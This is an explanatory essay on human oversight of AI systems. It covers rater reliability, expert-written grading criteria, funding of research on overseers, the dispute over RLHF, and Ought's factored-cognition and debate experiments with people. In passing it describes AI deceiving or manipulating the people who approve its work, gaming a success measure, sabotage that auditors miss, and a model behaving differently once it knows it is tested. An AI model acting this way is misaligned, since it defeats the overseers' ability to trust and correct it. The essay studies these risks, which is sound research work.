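By 2023, some paid workers were using language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them used a model. The share among raters may be lower, because choosing between two answers is less tempting to hand over than writing a summary. But if three raters paste the same question into the same chatbot, the three judgments the employer paid for provide roughly as much information as one.

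As models improved, developers also needed raters who knew more. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators while planning to expand its team of specialists tenfold. Some developers now have experts write scoring criteria and a model apply them. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model then scored the answers. This allows many more answers to be scored per hour of physicians' time, but a mistake in a criterion affects the score of every answer the model judges with it.

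Experts do not necessarily agree with one another more often than contractors do. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a test of professional tasks, experts comparing pieces of work agreed about 71% of the time, which is close to the rate for InstructGPT's contractors, though GDPval's tasks were much harder. An automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time.

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. For a multiple-choice question with K options, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist rejects it, the researchers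 record whether the AI avoided that option.

Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the rejected option. Its estimated accuracy is then

(K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A rejection contains less information than a correct answer, so at this accuracy the researchers would need almost four times as many rejections for an equally precise estimate. The method works only when the question has a fixed list of options, and the formula assumes that specialists never reject the correct one.

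AI raters are cheap enough that a developer can ask one the same question many times and take a vote. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues considered a similar idea. They surveyed 107 papers on crowd workflows and chains of language-model calls, and rebuilt three crowd workflows with models in place of workers. They concluded that the randomness in a model's answers differs from the diversity among people, so designers have to create variety deliberately, and that models have limited ability to check their own work. A developer therefore should not expect five answers from one model to reach the 84% that five independent raters would. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

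## Why was research on AI's users seldom counted as safety research?

People worried about extreme risks from AI seldom counted research on vigilance, trust or crowdsourcing as safety research. The reasons are hard to establish because funders rarely explain why they didn't fund something. For example, Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals described the work it wanted, and applicants had to infer what it didn't want.

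Most of the written arguments come from researchers in or near the AI safety community, who were advising students and colleagues on what to work on. Their posts and papers usually don't show whether these arguments influenced funders.

### Interfaces, products and present harms

In 2024 the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote an essay on a statistics blog about HCI researchers' criticisms of alignment research. A reader commented that a typical alignment researcher would see the user interface as one of many places where an advanced AI system could fail, and usually not the most worrying one. The reader was unsure how a better interface would help if a system had acquired a goal incompatible with human goals and was clever enough to manipulate people. Hullman replied that many people in HCI would be offended by the idea that their field is only about the final interface layer.

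The reader was partly right, since no screen design will reveal a goal hidden inside a neural network. But a system that manipulates people has to fool whoever reviews its work, and HCI and human factors researchers know how to measure how often reviewers are fooled.

The word "user" also covers both someone planning a holiday with a chatbot and an engineer who approves an AI agent's commands. Researchers might study whether the holiday planner enjoyed the conversation, or how many harmful commands the engineer approved. A grantmaker who sees a proposal about "user trust in AI assistants" could easily mistake either study for product design. No funder has said that it rejected proposals for this reason, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

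Other research on AI's users concerned harms that were already happening, such as biased hiring tools, and was usually called AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured how separate ethics and safety research had become, using 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. The links between the groups depended on a small number of authors, and removing even a few of them from the data made the groups much more separate.

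The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the two groups. If people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within a group when the groups were the same size, and about 82% would when one was nine times as large as the other. The study also found that safety and ethics researchers are further apart in the wider network of co-authors, which is better evidence of a real division.

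The study provides only indirect evidence about HCI, because its twelve conferences do not include the main venues for HCI and CSCW. The omission also suggests how far apart the fields are. Safety researchers who follow the machine learning conferences are unlikely to see a study of raters published at an HCI conference.

### Vocabulary and careers

The groups also used different words for similar things. Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation appeared long before anyone spoke of "scalable oversight", so a search for that phrase would not find it. Even people trying to bring the fields together had this problem. When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted a summary of their work on combining human and AI raters, one reader asked for more translation between the two fields' jargon and noted that the post never mentioned "active learning", the machine learning term for letting a model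 choose which examples people should label.

Some HCI researchers disliked the new vocabulary. A commenter on Hullman's essay quoted a paper arguing that human-centred computing researchers had spent over 40 years aligning technologies to people. The paper invited alignment researchers to use the existing theories and methods "instead of re-inventing them under new names", and suggested that the word "alignment" might be unnecessary. Hullman also remembers many HCI researchers bristling when Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline". Some of the better-resourced researchers responded by founding centres for human-centred AI or taking senior jobs at technology companies.

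Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying AI safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly argues that if AI safety were treated as a branch of ordinary safety engineering, experts in HCI and other fields would have their expertise recognised. It is plausible that some HCI researchers never applied to existential-risk funders because they did not share the funders' concerns, but neither source counts such people, so the size of this effect is unknown.

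Changing fields was also hard. Hullman thinks researchers who want to transform another field have to learn it well enough to prove their value, and that HCI researchers who want to change alignment research might have to become machine learning researchers for a while. She thinks HCI-oriented papers may not be easy to publish at machine learning conferences. She also sees little reason for the average machine learning researcher to move toward HCI, because collaborations between the two fields are slow and machine learning moves fast.

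Research on AI's users was never completely separate from safety research. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary written for the effective altruism community, credits researchers in safety, ethics and HCI alike with demonstrating the method's problems for years.

### Would companies pay for the research anyway?

A foundation adds little by paying for work that a company would fund anyway, such as better screens for its raters, and could spend the money on something no company wants. Neglectedness is one of Coefficient Giving's criteria for choosing causes, but whether it turned down research on overseers for this reason is not documented.

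*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best evidence for the argument. It covers 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category was "enhancing human feedback", with 31 papers, or 39%. Delaney, Guest and Williams also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did all three. They thought three other areas might progress slowly without outside money: simple demonstrations of AI deception, risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. A funder reading this could reasonably conclude that research on human feedback did not need charitable funding.

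But the category covers training methods, including ones that replace human raters with AI, and a paper could belong to it without measuring raters' mistakes. None of the eleven categories is about how accurately people oversee AI, so the 39% doesn't show how much companies were publishing on that subject. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to put more effort into RLHF than into debate, because its benefits would come sooner and were more certain.

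Commercial incentives work well when customers notice a failure and blame the company. If a coding assistant writes programs that crash, customers will leave, so the company has a strong reason to find raters who can recognise crashing programs. The incentive is much weaker when customers don't notice the failure. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted extra wrong answers, which a company judging its model by approval alone would have counted as an improvement. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the worry that the method does whatever "makes you hit the 'approve' button", even if that means deceiving the person who presses it.

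Choosing designs by user satisfaction can even weaken oversight. A company that chose among Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's cognitive forcing designs by customer ratings would have dropped the ones that most reduced overreliance on AI.

One commenter on Hullman's essay described a related difficulty in large companies, especially in regulated industries. These companies have growing incentives to review the harms their AI products might cause, but a product team may simply publish training materials with instructions to verify every result, which users soon ignore. The commenter asked how to design a system that gets people to check the results. Hullman thought the provider would struggle to do this if users had no incentive to check.

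These incentives may improve. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety will become critical to a model's usefulness as models act more independently, since people won't want an agent that deletes the wrong files. But it also argues that markets and other institutions adapt too slowly to be relied on.

Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to test their own systems but may design tests that are easy to pass. They therefore think it might be valuable for governments and philanthropists to support research on safety evaluations however much the companies spend. The same argument applies to human oversight. A company that reassures customers by promising that a person approves every risky action gains little from publishing a study in which that person misses a third of the harmful ones.

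Companies may also keep their findings private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons, including the risk that research making a model both safer and more capable could help competitors. This secrecy makes the neglectedness argument harder to test, since companies may know far more about their raters than they have published. It also weakens the argument, because private findings do not help outside auditors or regulators.

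The neglectedness argument is therefore a good reason not to fund more pleasant interfaces or routine improvements to RLHF, but it doesn't justify ignoring studies of the errors that overseers miss.

### The dispute over RLHF

Some people in the safety community worried that human feedback research would do harm by making AI more useful and therefore more profitable. Companies would then invest more, and dangerous systems might arrive before anyone knew how to control them.

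Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, defended his research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible alignment strategies involve people judging an AI system's actions, perhaps with AI help, and that researchers learn more about the weaknesses of these strategies by building them. Debate and similar methods need many of the same techniques. He also thought that deliberately leaving models less useful could backfire, because people would underestimate AI and then invest more abruptly when they found out what it could do. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

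Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved greatly since GPT-3, and that RLHF had made only a modest further difference. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public had not realised how good language models had become. He also argued that somebody else would have used RLHF before long.

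They turned out to agree on more than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to accept that. What they still disagreed about was how much it mattered:

- Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would have arrived between one and four weeks later.
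- Habryka's figure was between 8 and 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building general intelligence, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had set off a much more dangerous race between companies.

Both sets of figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT's success. The chatbot had an alter ego, Sydney, that threatened users, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. But that belief rested on another person's guess, and the chatbot also searched the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it. The InstructGPT results are firmer evidence of RLHF's commercial value, because they showed that human feedback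 could make a small model preferable to a far larger one.

The defenders of RLHF also conceded in the same discussion that methods such as debate had needed models about a hundred times larger than expected, so researchers could perhaps have worked on something else while they waited for other people to develop RLHF.

The worry that research on human overseers will help make AI more capable applies to some studies more than others. If a study shows that raters catch more bugs after a short break, a company can use the finding to collect better training data and build a more capable model. A study of how often auditors overlook sabotage produces nothing to train on, although a company with better auditors may feel able to release its systems sooner.

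Habryka's worry about speeding up AI does not explain what Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, did, though the argument itself is well documented. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for human feedback research in 2021 and funded several of them. If fear of speeding up AI had been decisive, it would have avoided RLHF before it avoided studies of rater fatigue.

### How many experimenters did AI safety want?

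In 2019 *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed studying debate in experiments with people. Three years later Vael Gates, who had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, published a post discouraging most social scientists from taking the title literally.

Gates thought the article described a narrow job, for someone with roughly doctoral training who had run many experiments on people, could program, and could work closely with machine learning researchers. Gates fitted the description, having run an experiment with thousands of participants and collaborated with computer scientists at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. But Gates's rough estimate was that there were zero to two openings a year. OpenAI and Ought were hiring when the article came out, and in 2022 DeepMind was filling one position.

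An applicant for the DeepMind job told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people. This is one account of part of one hiring process, but it suggests that a psychologist without a machine learning background might have been rejected before experience with experiments counted.

Gates recommended that social scientists do technical or theoretical safety research if they could, and otherwise consider AI policy, operations, or building the safety community, which was Gates's own preference. Gates also admitted that running human experiments that copied AI experiments as closely as possible did not sound fun. Many people study psychology to understand how people think, but these experiments mainly tested AI methods.

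The post was sensible career advice, because someone who spends five years preparing for a job that opens once a year is taking a large risk. Gates presented the post as a "hot take", said it was about the jobs available at the time, and acknowledged that there could be more later.

But the number of openings does not show how valuable the work would be. Few organisations were hiring because few had money for such experiments, which philanthropists, among others, could have provided. A funder who took the lack of jobs as a lack of need would have been reasoning in a circle, though there is no evidence that any did. The post more likely reduced the supply of researchers, since psychologists who followed its advice would not have written grant proposals for experiments on overseers.

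### Critch's ranking

Some people concerned about extinction thought the community was undervaluing work that involved real people. Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas out of ten for how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and for how much a researcher would learn from them about the problem. He also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015, was in 2020, and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. Four of the areas were:

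| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers moved into human-robot interaction, because they would have to think more often about real people's desires, values and vulnerabilities. He believed there was more than a 1% chance of this happening if a hundred more researchers made it their goal. He also expected society to have trouble keeping track of what advanced AI systems do, just as a robot's possible movements are too complex for a person to track consciously. His main reservation was that some researchers in the field were studying how to deceive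 people.

He found it hard to say how neglected human-robot interaction was. The field was established, so he thought newcomers looking for an empty one should subtract about a point from his neglect scores. But it was still far smaller than he wanted.

He gave preference learning, which includes the human feedback methods used to train AI, a low score because of both objections discussed above. He argued that advertisers and technology companies would fund it anyway, and that it would help them release products sooner, leaving less time to agree on international treaties about AI. He thought the second objection also applied to most alignment research.

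Critch's scores only partly support the charge of neglect. His ten areas did not include HCI or human factors, even though he wanted more attention to people. He valued human-robot interaction mainly for its effect on AI researchers' habits of thought, and did not argue that it would help overseers catch more errors. Someone who accepted all his scores could still have ignored the research on vigilance and automation bias.

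### Is the human judge the right thing to improve?

Hullman doubted that HCI researchers were needed for the problems machine learning researchers already recognised, such as how to ask raters for comparisons and how much to ask of each rater. She suspected that decision science or psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception) had more relevant answers. Machine learning researchers could probably work out much of the rest themselves, perhaps more efficiently than by searching a field as large and varied as HCI.

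She thought HCI researchers could contribute more at an earlier stage. She compared them to a statistician who is asked for a better way to analyse some data and replies that the client needs to collect different data. An HCI researcher asked to improve a rating screen might similarly object that the raters are not the people the system will affect, or that choosing between two answers reveals little about what they need. Such advice can be very valuable, but a team that has already chosen its method does not welcome it. This may help explain why alignment researchers who knew about HCI still did not ask for it.

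A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection. The commenter thought that making people more accurate was doomed as a research priority, because people are inconsistent even in good conditions and their conclusions change with how an argument is framed or what they happen to have read. The commenter wanted AI systems to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. A sufficiently capable AI could then predict a review committee's feedback on its plan and use the prediction in place of a real review. The commenter added that real reviewers can be manipulated.

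On this view, as in the Berkeley center's plans, studying how reviewers make mistakes is useful mainly for building a better model of them.

Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate, which requires some form of human input. They accepted that people might have less to do once an AI had passed such a test. But they expected people to have to keep checking, because values change over time and an AI that knows when it is being tested could behave differently afterward.

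## What did Ought's experiments with human participants find?

The nonprofit Ought is the clearest case of existential-risk philanthropy paying for experiments on people. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it. Between 2018 and early 2020, its staff tested whether groups could solve hard problems when each person saw only a small part of the problem. One of the best-known proposals for supervising advanced AI depends on whether groups can do this.

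### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into small ones that separate workers answer without seeing the whole. Ought (2018) set out to learn whether people who "don't know the big picture" could solve difficult problems this way.

One question Ought later used was how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. Ought's decomposition divides the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The work might go like this, with made-up numbers.

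1. Ana receives the question. She asks two subquestions: what is the volume of the frog, and what is the volume of one of its cells?
2. Ben sees only the first subquestion. He asks other workers for the frog's length, width and height, gets back 8, 4 and 3 millimetres, and reports about 100 cubic millimetres.
3. Carl sees only the second and reports 2,000 cubic micrometres.
4. Ana converts Ben's answer to 100 billion cubic micrometres, divides by 2,000, and gets 50 million cells.

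Neither Ben nor Carl needs to know that anyone is counting cells. But if Carl mistakes a cell's diameter for its radius, his volume will be eight times too large and Ana's answer eight times too small. She sees only his number, so she can't tell that it is wrong unless she knows roughly how big cells are or asks someone else.

Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, would build a capable AI system out of such steps. Developers start with an AI that imitates what a person does in a few minutes. In the amplification step, a person answers harder questions by passing subquestions to copies of that AI. The developers then train a new AI to give the group's answers directly, and copies of the new AI answer the subquestions in the next round. If the person always asks two subquestions and each new AI copies its group perfectly, the AI stands in for a tree of 2,047 people after ten rounds.

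It is much easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes than in ten years, and a person can check a small step more easily than a long project. But the proposal is useful only if splitting up the work doesn't reduce the AI's ability too much. Otherwise, companies will have a strong incentive to train AI another way. Ought's experiments were about this loss of ability and could not show whether an AI built this way would stay safe.

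### Reading tests and programming puzzles

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with a web app called Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants broke reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, into pieces and had 90 seconds for each piece.

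Ought reported that questions one person can answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought's staff came to prefer limiting how much text a participant could read and write. Participants also lacked shared habits, such as knowing when to return unused time for others to use. Stuhlmüller thought they could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. On factored cognition in general, he said only that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

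In Ought's other experiment that autumn, participants took turns on each problem and did not have to build a tree of subquestions. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next, who had not seen the problem before. The players solved four of the 40 problems.

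This was not a decisive failure, because most problems got little attention. Players took 281 turns, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. They did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and not every participant could have solved the puzzles alone. They concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. The scoring was also strict, and one problem counted as unsolved because its answer was off by 0.00000001.

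The records of individual problems are more informative than the success rate. In the longest chain, 41 players worked for ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total. One of them introduced a mistake in a single line of code, and it was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was not enough time to both understand the problem and check the program for bugs, so each player had to trust the earlier players' work.

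One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same person made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Participants had begun to deal with such problems by labelling their notes and using some turns just to tidy up. Most played only a few times, so they had little chance to get good at this.

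Goldhaber and Evans considered factored cognition only superficially similar to crowdsourcing, although they thought crowdsourcing research was a useful source of evidence.

### Experts who lie

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge experts' answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If a judge can tell whether an expert is right, nobody needs to rebuild the expert's ability out of small steps. Judgments of which answer is better can also serve as a reward for training an AI.

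The new experiments resembled debate, with human experts in place of the AI systems. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts had read the full review. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who used the same procedure to work out which expert was honest.

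These trees of questions grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

Ought hoped participants would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tactics suited only this game and these reviews. Even well-trained participants made avoidable mistakes. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest expert, so its staff decided to devise strategies themselves and test them on smaller problems.

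### Judging arguments one step at a time

William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues at Ought published the most careful of these experiments in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

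Participants saw one step at a time. Some judged how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was if its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The experts also made simpler versions with no evidence at all, or with quotations but no subclaims. Participants made 2,722 judgments in total.

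| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

In the last row, ten of the eleven accepted claims were true. This is encouraging if false approvals are the main danger, but the method also rejected more than half of the true claims.

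But Saunders and colleagues chose the passing marks after seeing the data, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false approvals rare. In the last row, a step passed if roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave it was above 23%. They also tried a rule that required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50%. Under that rule, the method accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, for an accuracy of just under 60%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

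The advantage of splitting an argument into more steps is even less certain. The accuracy figures in the last two rows differ by four points, and with about 50 claims, chance could easily move either figure by ten. Some judges of the longer arguments also saw more text than judges of the shorter ones. Saunders and colleagues said that their results did not show whether the difference was significant.

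The researchers learned more from the individual mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The rest of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation did. According to the researchers, a false claim could look more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but would look less than 10% likely given the whole review.

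Judges also overlooked gaps in the reasoning. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history. Nobody could point this out in the rebuttal, because the rules allowed only quotations. Under the rule with the 50% mark, such unnoticed gaps contributed to eight of the nine false approvals.

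Requiring every step to pass creates another difficulty for larger problems. Suppose judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A sound argument with four steps then passes 66% of the time, and one with thirty steps only 4% of the time. Larger trees therefore need either much more accurate judges or a way to recover from individual mistakes.

Ought's judges disagreed widely and tended to judge claims true, even those that experts had written to be false. Ought combined their judgments by taking a percentile on each step, which treats careful and careless judges alike. Crowdsourcing researchers had worked on such problems for decades, and the Dawid-Skene model, for example, weights judges by their reliability. Ought averaged more than seven judgments per step, which might have been enough overlap to try such weighting, although it would not have supplied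 context that all the judges lacked.

The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to choose claims that suited short arguments. Many participants also judged several steps of the same argument. Saunders and colleagues listed these weaknesses and planned to choose claims independently in future and test longer arguments.

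### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to Ought, all for general support: $525,000 in May 2018, $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019, and $1,593,333 in January 2020. They total $3,118,333, about five times the $604,505 in grants that came closest to the strict definition of research on human overseers.

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains the first grant. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected, and thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and change his plans. Christiano's excitement about Ought also helped persuade Open Philanthropy, which trusted his judgment. He had proposed iterated amplification, the idea Ought would test, and he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and gave Ought money himself.

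Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers from Ought and would judge progress largely by whether the research impressed it and its technical advisers. Ought planned to hire a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. By the end of 2018 it had decided it also needed someone whose main job was to run experiments, and in 2019 it assembled ten academics to review its designs. An HCI group might have started with an experimenter and reviewers like these, but Ought did recognise that it lacked them.

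For the last grant, Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* adds only that a committee set the amount. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives the amount as $1,333,333. Neither organisation explains the $260,000 difference, which another donor may have paid. Open Philanthropy's pages list no later grant to Ought.

Ought's other funders included the Future of Life Institute, which gave $225,000 over two years, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $10,000. The Future of Life Institute's money helped pay for the experiment with film reviews.

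More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's funding for Ought came in the last two grants, around the time Ought published its last detailed results from experiments on people. Much of the money probably paid for the language-model work that followed, so counting all $3.1 million as funding for research on human overseers would overstate how much that research received.

### The turn to language models

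Ought had always planned to replace its human participants with AI systems. In 2019 it said it used people because AI systems were not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. It had already trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split up questions such as "Which school attended by the physicist Ernest Rutherford was founded last?" The system searched Google for answers to the parts and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

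Much better models arrived soon afterward. LessWrong's *Ought*, a list of posts about the organisation, includes a December 2020 invitation to test a research assistant based on GPT-3. The assistant, Elicit, became Ought's main project. Its first major use was helping people review scientific literature. In *Ought's theory of change*, Ought calls itself an "applied machine learning lab" with a mission to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning".

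Ought kept the idea of checking work step by step. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun compare two ways to build an AI system. Developers can reward it for good final results, or divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise those steps. For example, a system that advises a business could be trained on whatever decisions turned out to be profitable, or trained to make decisions that look good in advance to a well-informed supervisor (Ought, 2022).

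They argue that supervising steps is useful now for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can wait for the outcome, and that in the long run it should also make systems less likely to cause a catastrophe by gaming the measure of success. If a person can see the whole plan while checking each step, the method avoids much of the loss of context that troubled Ought's judges, but it no longer tests whether people can do without that context.

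OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that rewarding correct steps led to more correct answers in mathematics than rewarding only the final result. This supports the newer idea in a field where steps are unusually easy to check, but it provides little evidence about workers who see only one step.

Ought did not publish the larger experiments that Saunders and colleagues had planned. The AI safety writer Wei Dai later asked, in a comment on Evans's announcement of the film-review results, what had happened and what it implied for alignment plans based on factored cognition. He did not find the results very conclusive. The arrival of GPT-3 is a plausible reason Ought changed course, but it doesn't show whether the original idea works.

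### Do hard problems factor?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the results were predictable. In August 2022 he argued that people who have worked in a company know that most intellectual work is hard to divide into independent pieces. Organisations fail even when their members are trying to help, because it is hard to coordinate and to define what one person needs from another. He took the relay results as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that often one person ended up ignoring them and solving the whole problem. Wentworth warned that his post was deliberately one-sided and less kind than his considered view.

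He accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line. But an alignment plan built on factored cognition has to split up nearly every problem, and a single problem that can't be split may be enough to make the plan fail. An engineer who commented on his post gave an example from designing devices with lasers. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes the best solution to a problem with a chip was to recognise that users' requirements were not quite what the team had thought. According to the engineer, ten people could design such a device if they constantly explained things to one another, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

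Wentworth also thinks a large tree could select for persuasive errors, even if everyone in it is honest. A worker far down the tree might send up an alarming but false message. If the people above find it compelling, they will pass it on, while duller, more accurate answers go no further.

Wei Dai replied that organisations have trouble largely because their members want different things, and that copies of one AI would not compete for promotion. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination failures in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal.

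Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but developers could teach an elaborate procedure to one AI and copy it. They could therefore put far more effort into preparation than any human organisation could. Wentworth found this the most convincing of the replies and said that testing it on people should be a high priority.

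Ought's experiments could not have tested factored cognition. The relay players were mostly strangers with little practice, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that ten minutes would be nearly impossible for one of the harder puzzles. He guessed that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person working alone, but he still thought factored cognition might work for AI. Since a supporter and a critic both expected the relay to go badly, its failure gave neither of them much reason to change their mind.

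To learn more, researchers could have trained stable teams for weeks, given each member 10, 30 or 60 minutes, and compared the teams with individuals who had the same total time. Shah's argument would look stronger if the teams' disadvantage shrank quickly with practice, and Wentworth's would look stronger if it stayed large even for experienced teams with an hour per member.

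## Can people judge AI answers better with debate, critique or AI assistance?

In February 2019, a month before Ought began asking participants to judge experts' answers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell also proposed using people in place of AI systems. Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested testing debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, but Irving and Askell wrote that the human judge was the most uncertain part of the method, and that researchers could study it without waiting for better AI. HCI researchers had long used a similar method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet.

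### The debate game

When two AI systems debate a question, the human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers reward the winner, so both systems learn to convince the judge. Irving and Askell's central hypothesis is that debaters who play as well as possible will give true and useful answers.

In their example, an AI assistant helps someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who knows nothing about passport services can still follow this. The judge also doesn't need to hear about jet lag or the cost of flights, because a skilled debater would have raised its strongest objection. If that one fails, the others would probably fail too.

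How well debate works depends largely on the judge. Someone who can follow a careful argument, and who gives up a prejudice once a debater exposes it, may reach answers they could not have found alone. But if judges like to hear their prejudices confirmed, they will reward debaters for confirming them, and training will make the debaters better at it. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes the judgments of weaker ones worse. They called this only an intuition and did not know whether most people are above that threshold. They hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", much as forecasting tournaments had identified unusually accurate forecasters.

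An experiment needs a suitable task to test any of this. Their main criteria were:

- The experimenters know the right answer, but the judge does not, and the wrong answer is plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise the experimenters could simply ask the judge.
- A complete proof is too long to fit into the debate, so the debaters have to find the point that matters.
- The judge can check some of the facts.
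- The debaters have no "tells". A person may hesitate before lying, but an AI system need not.

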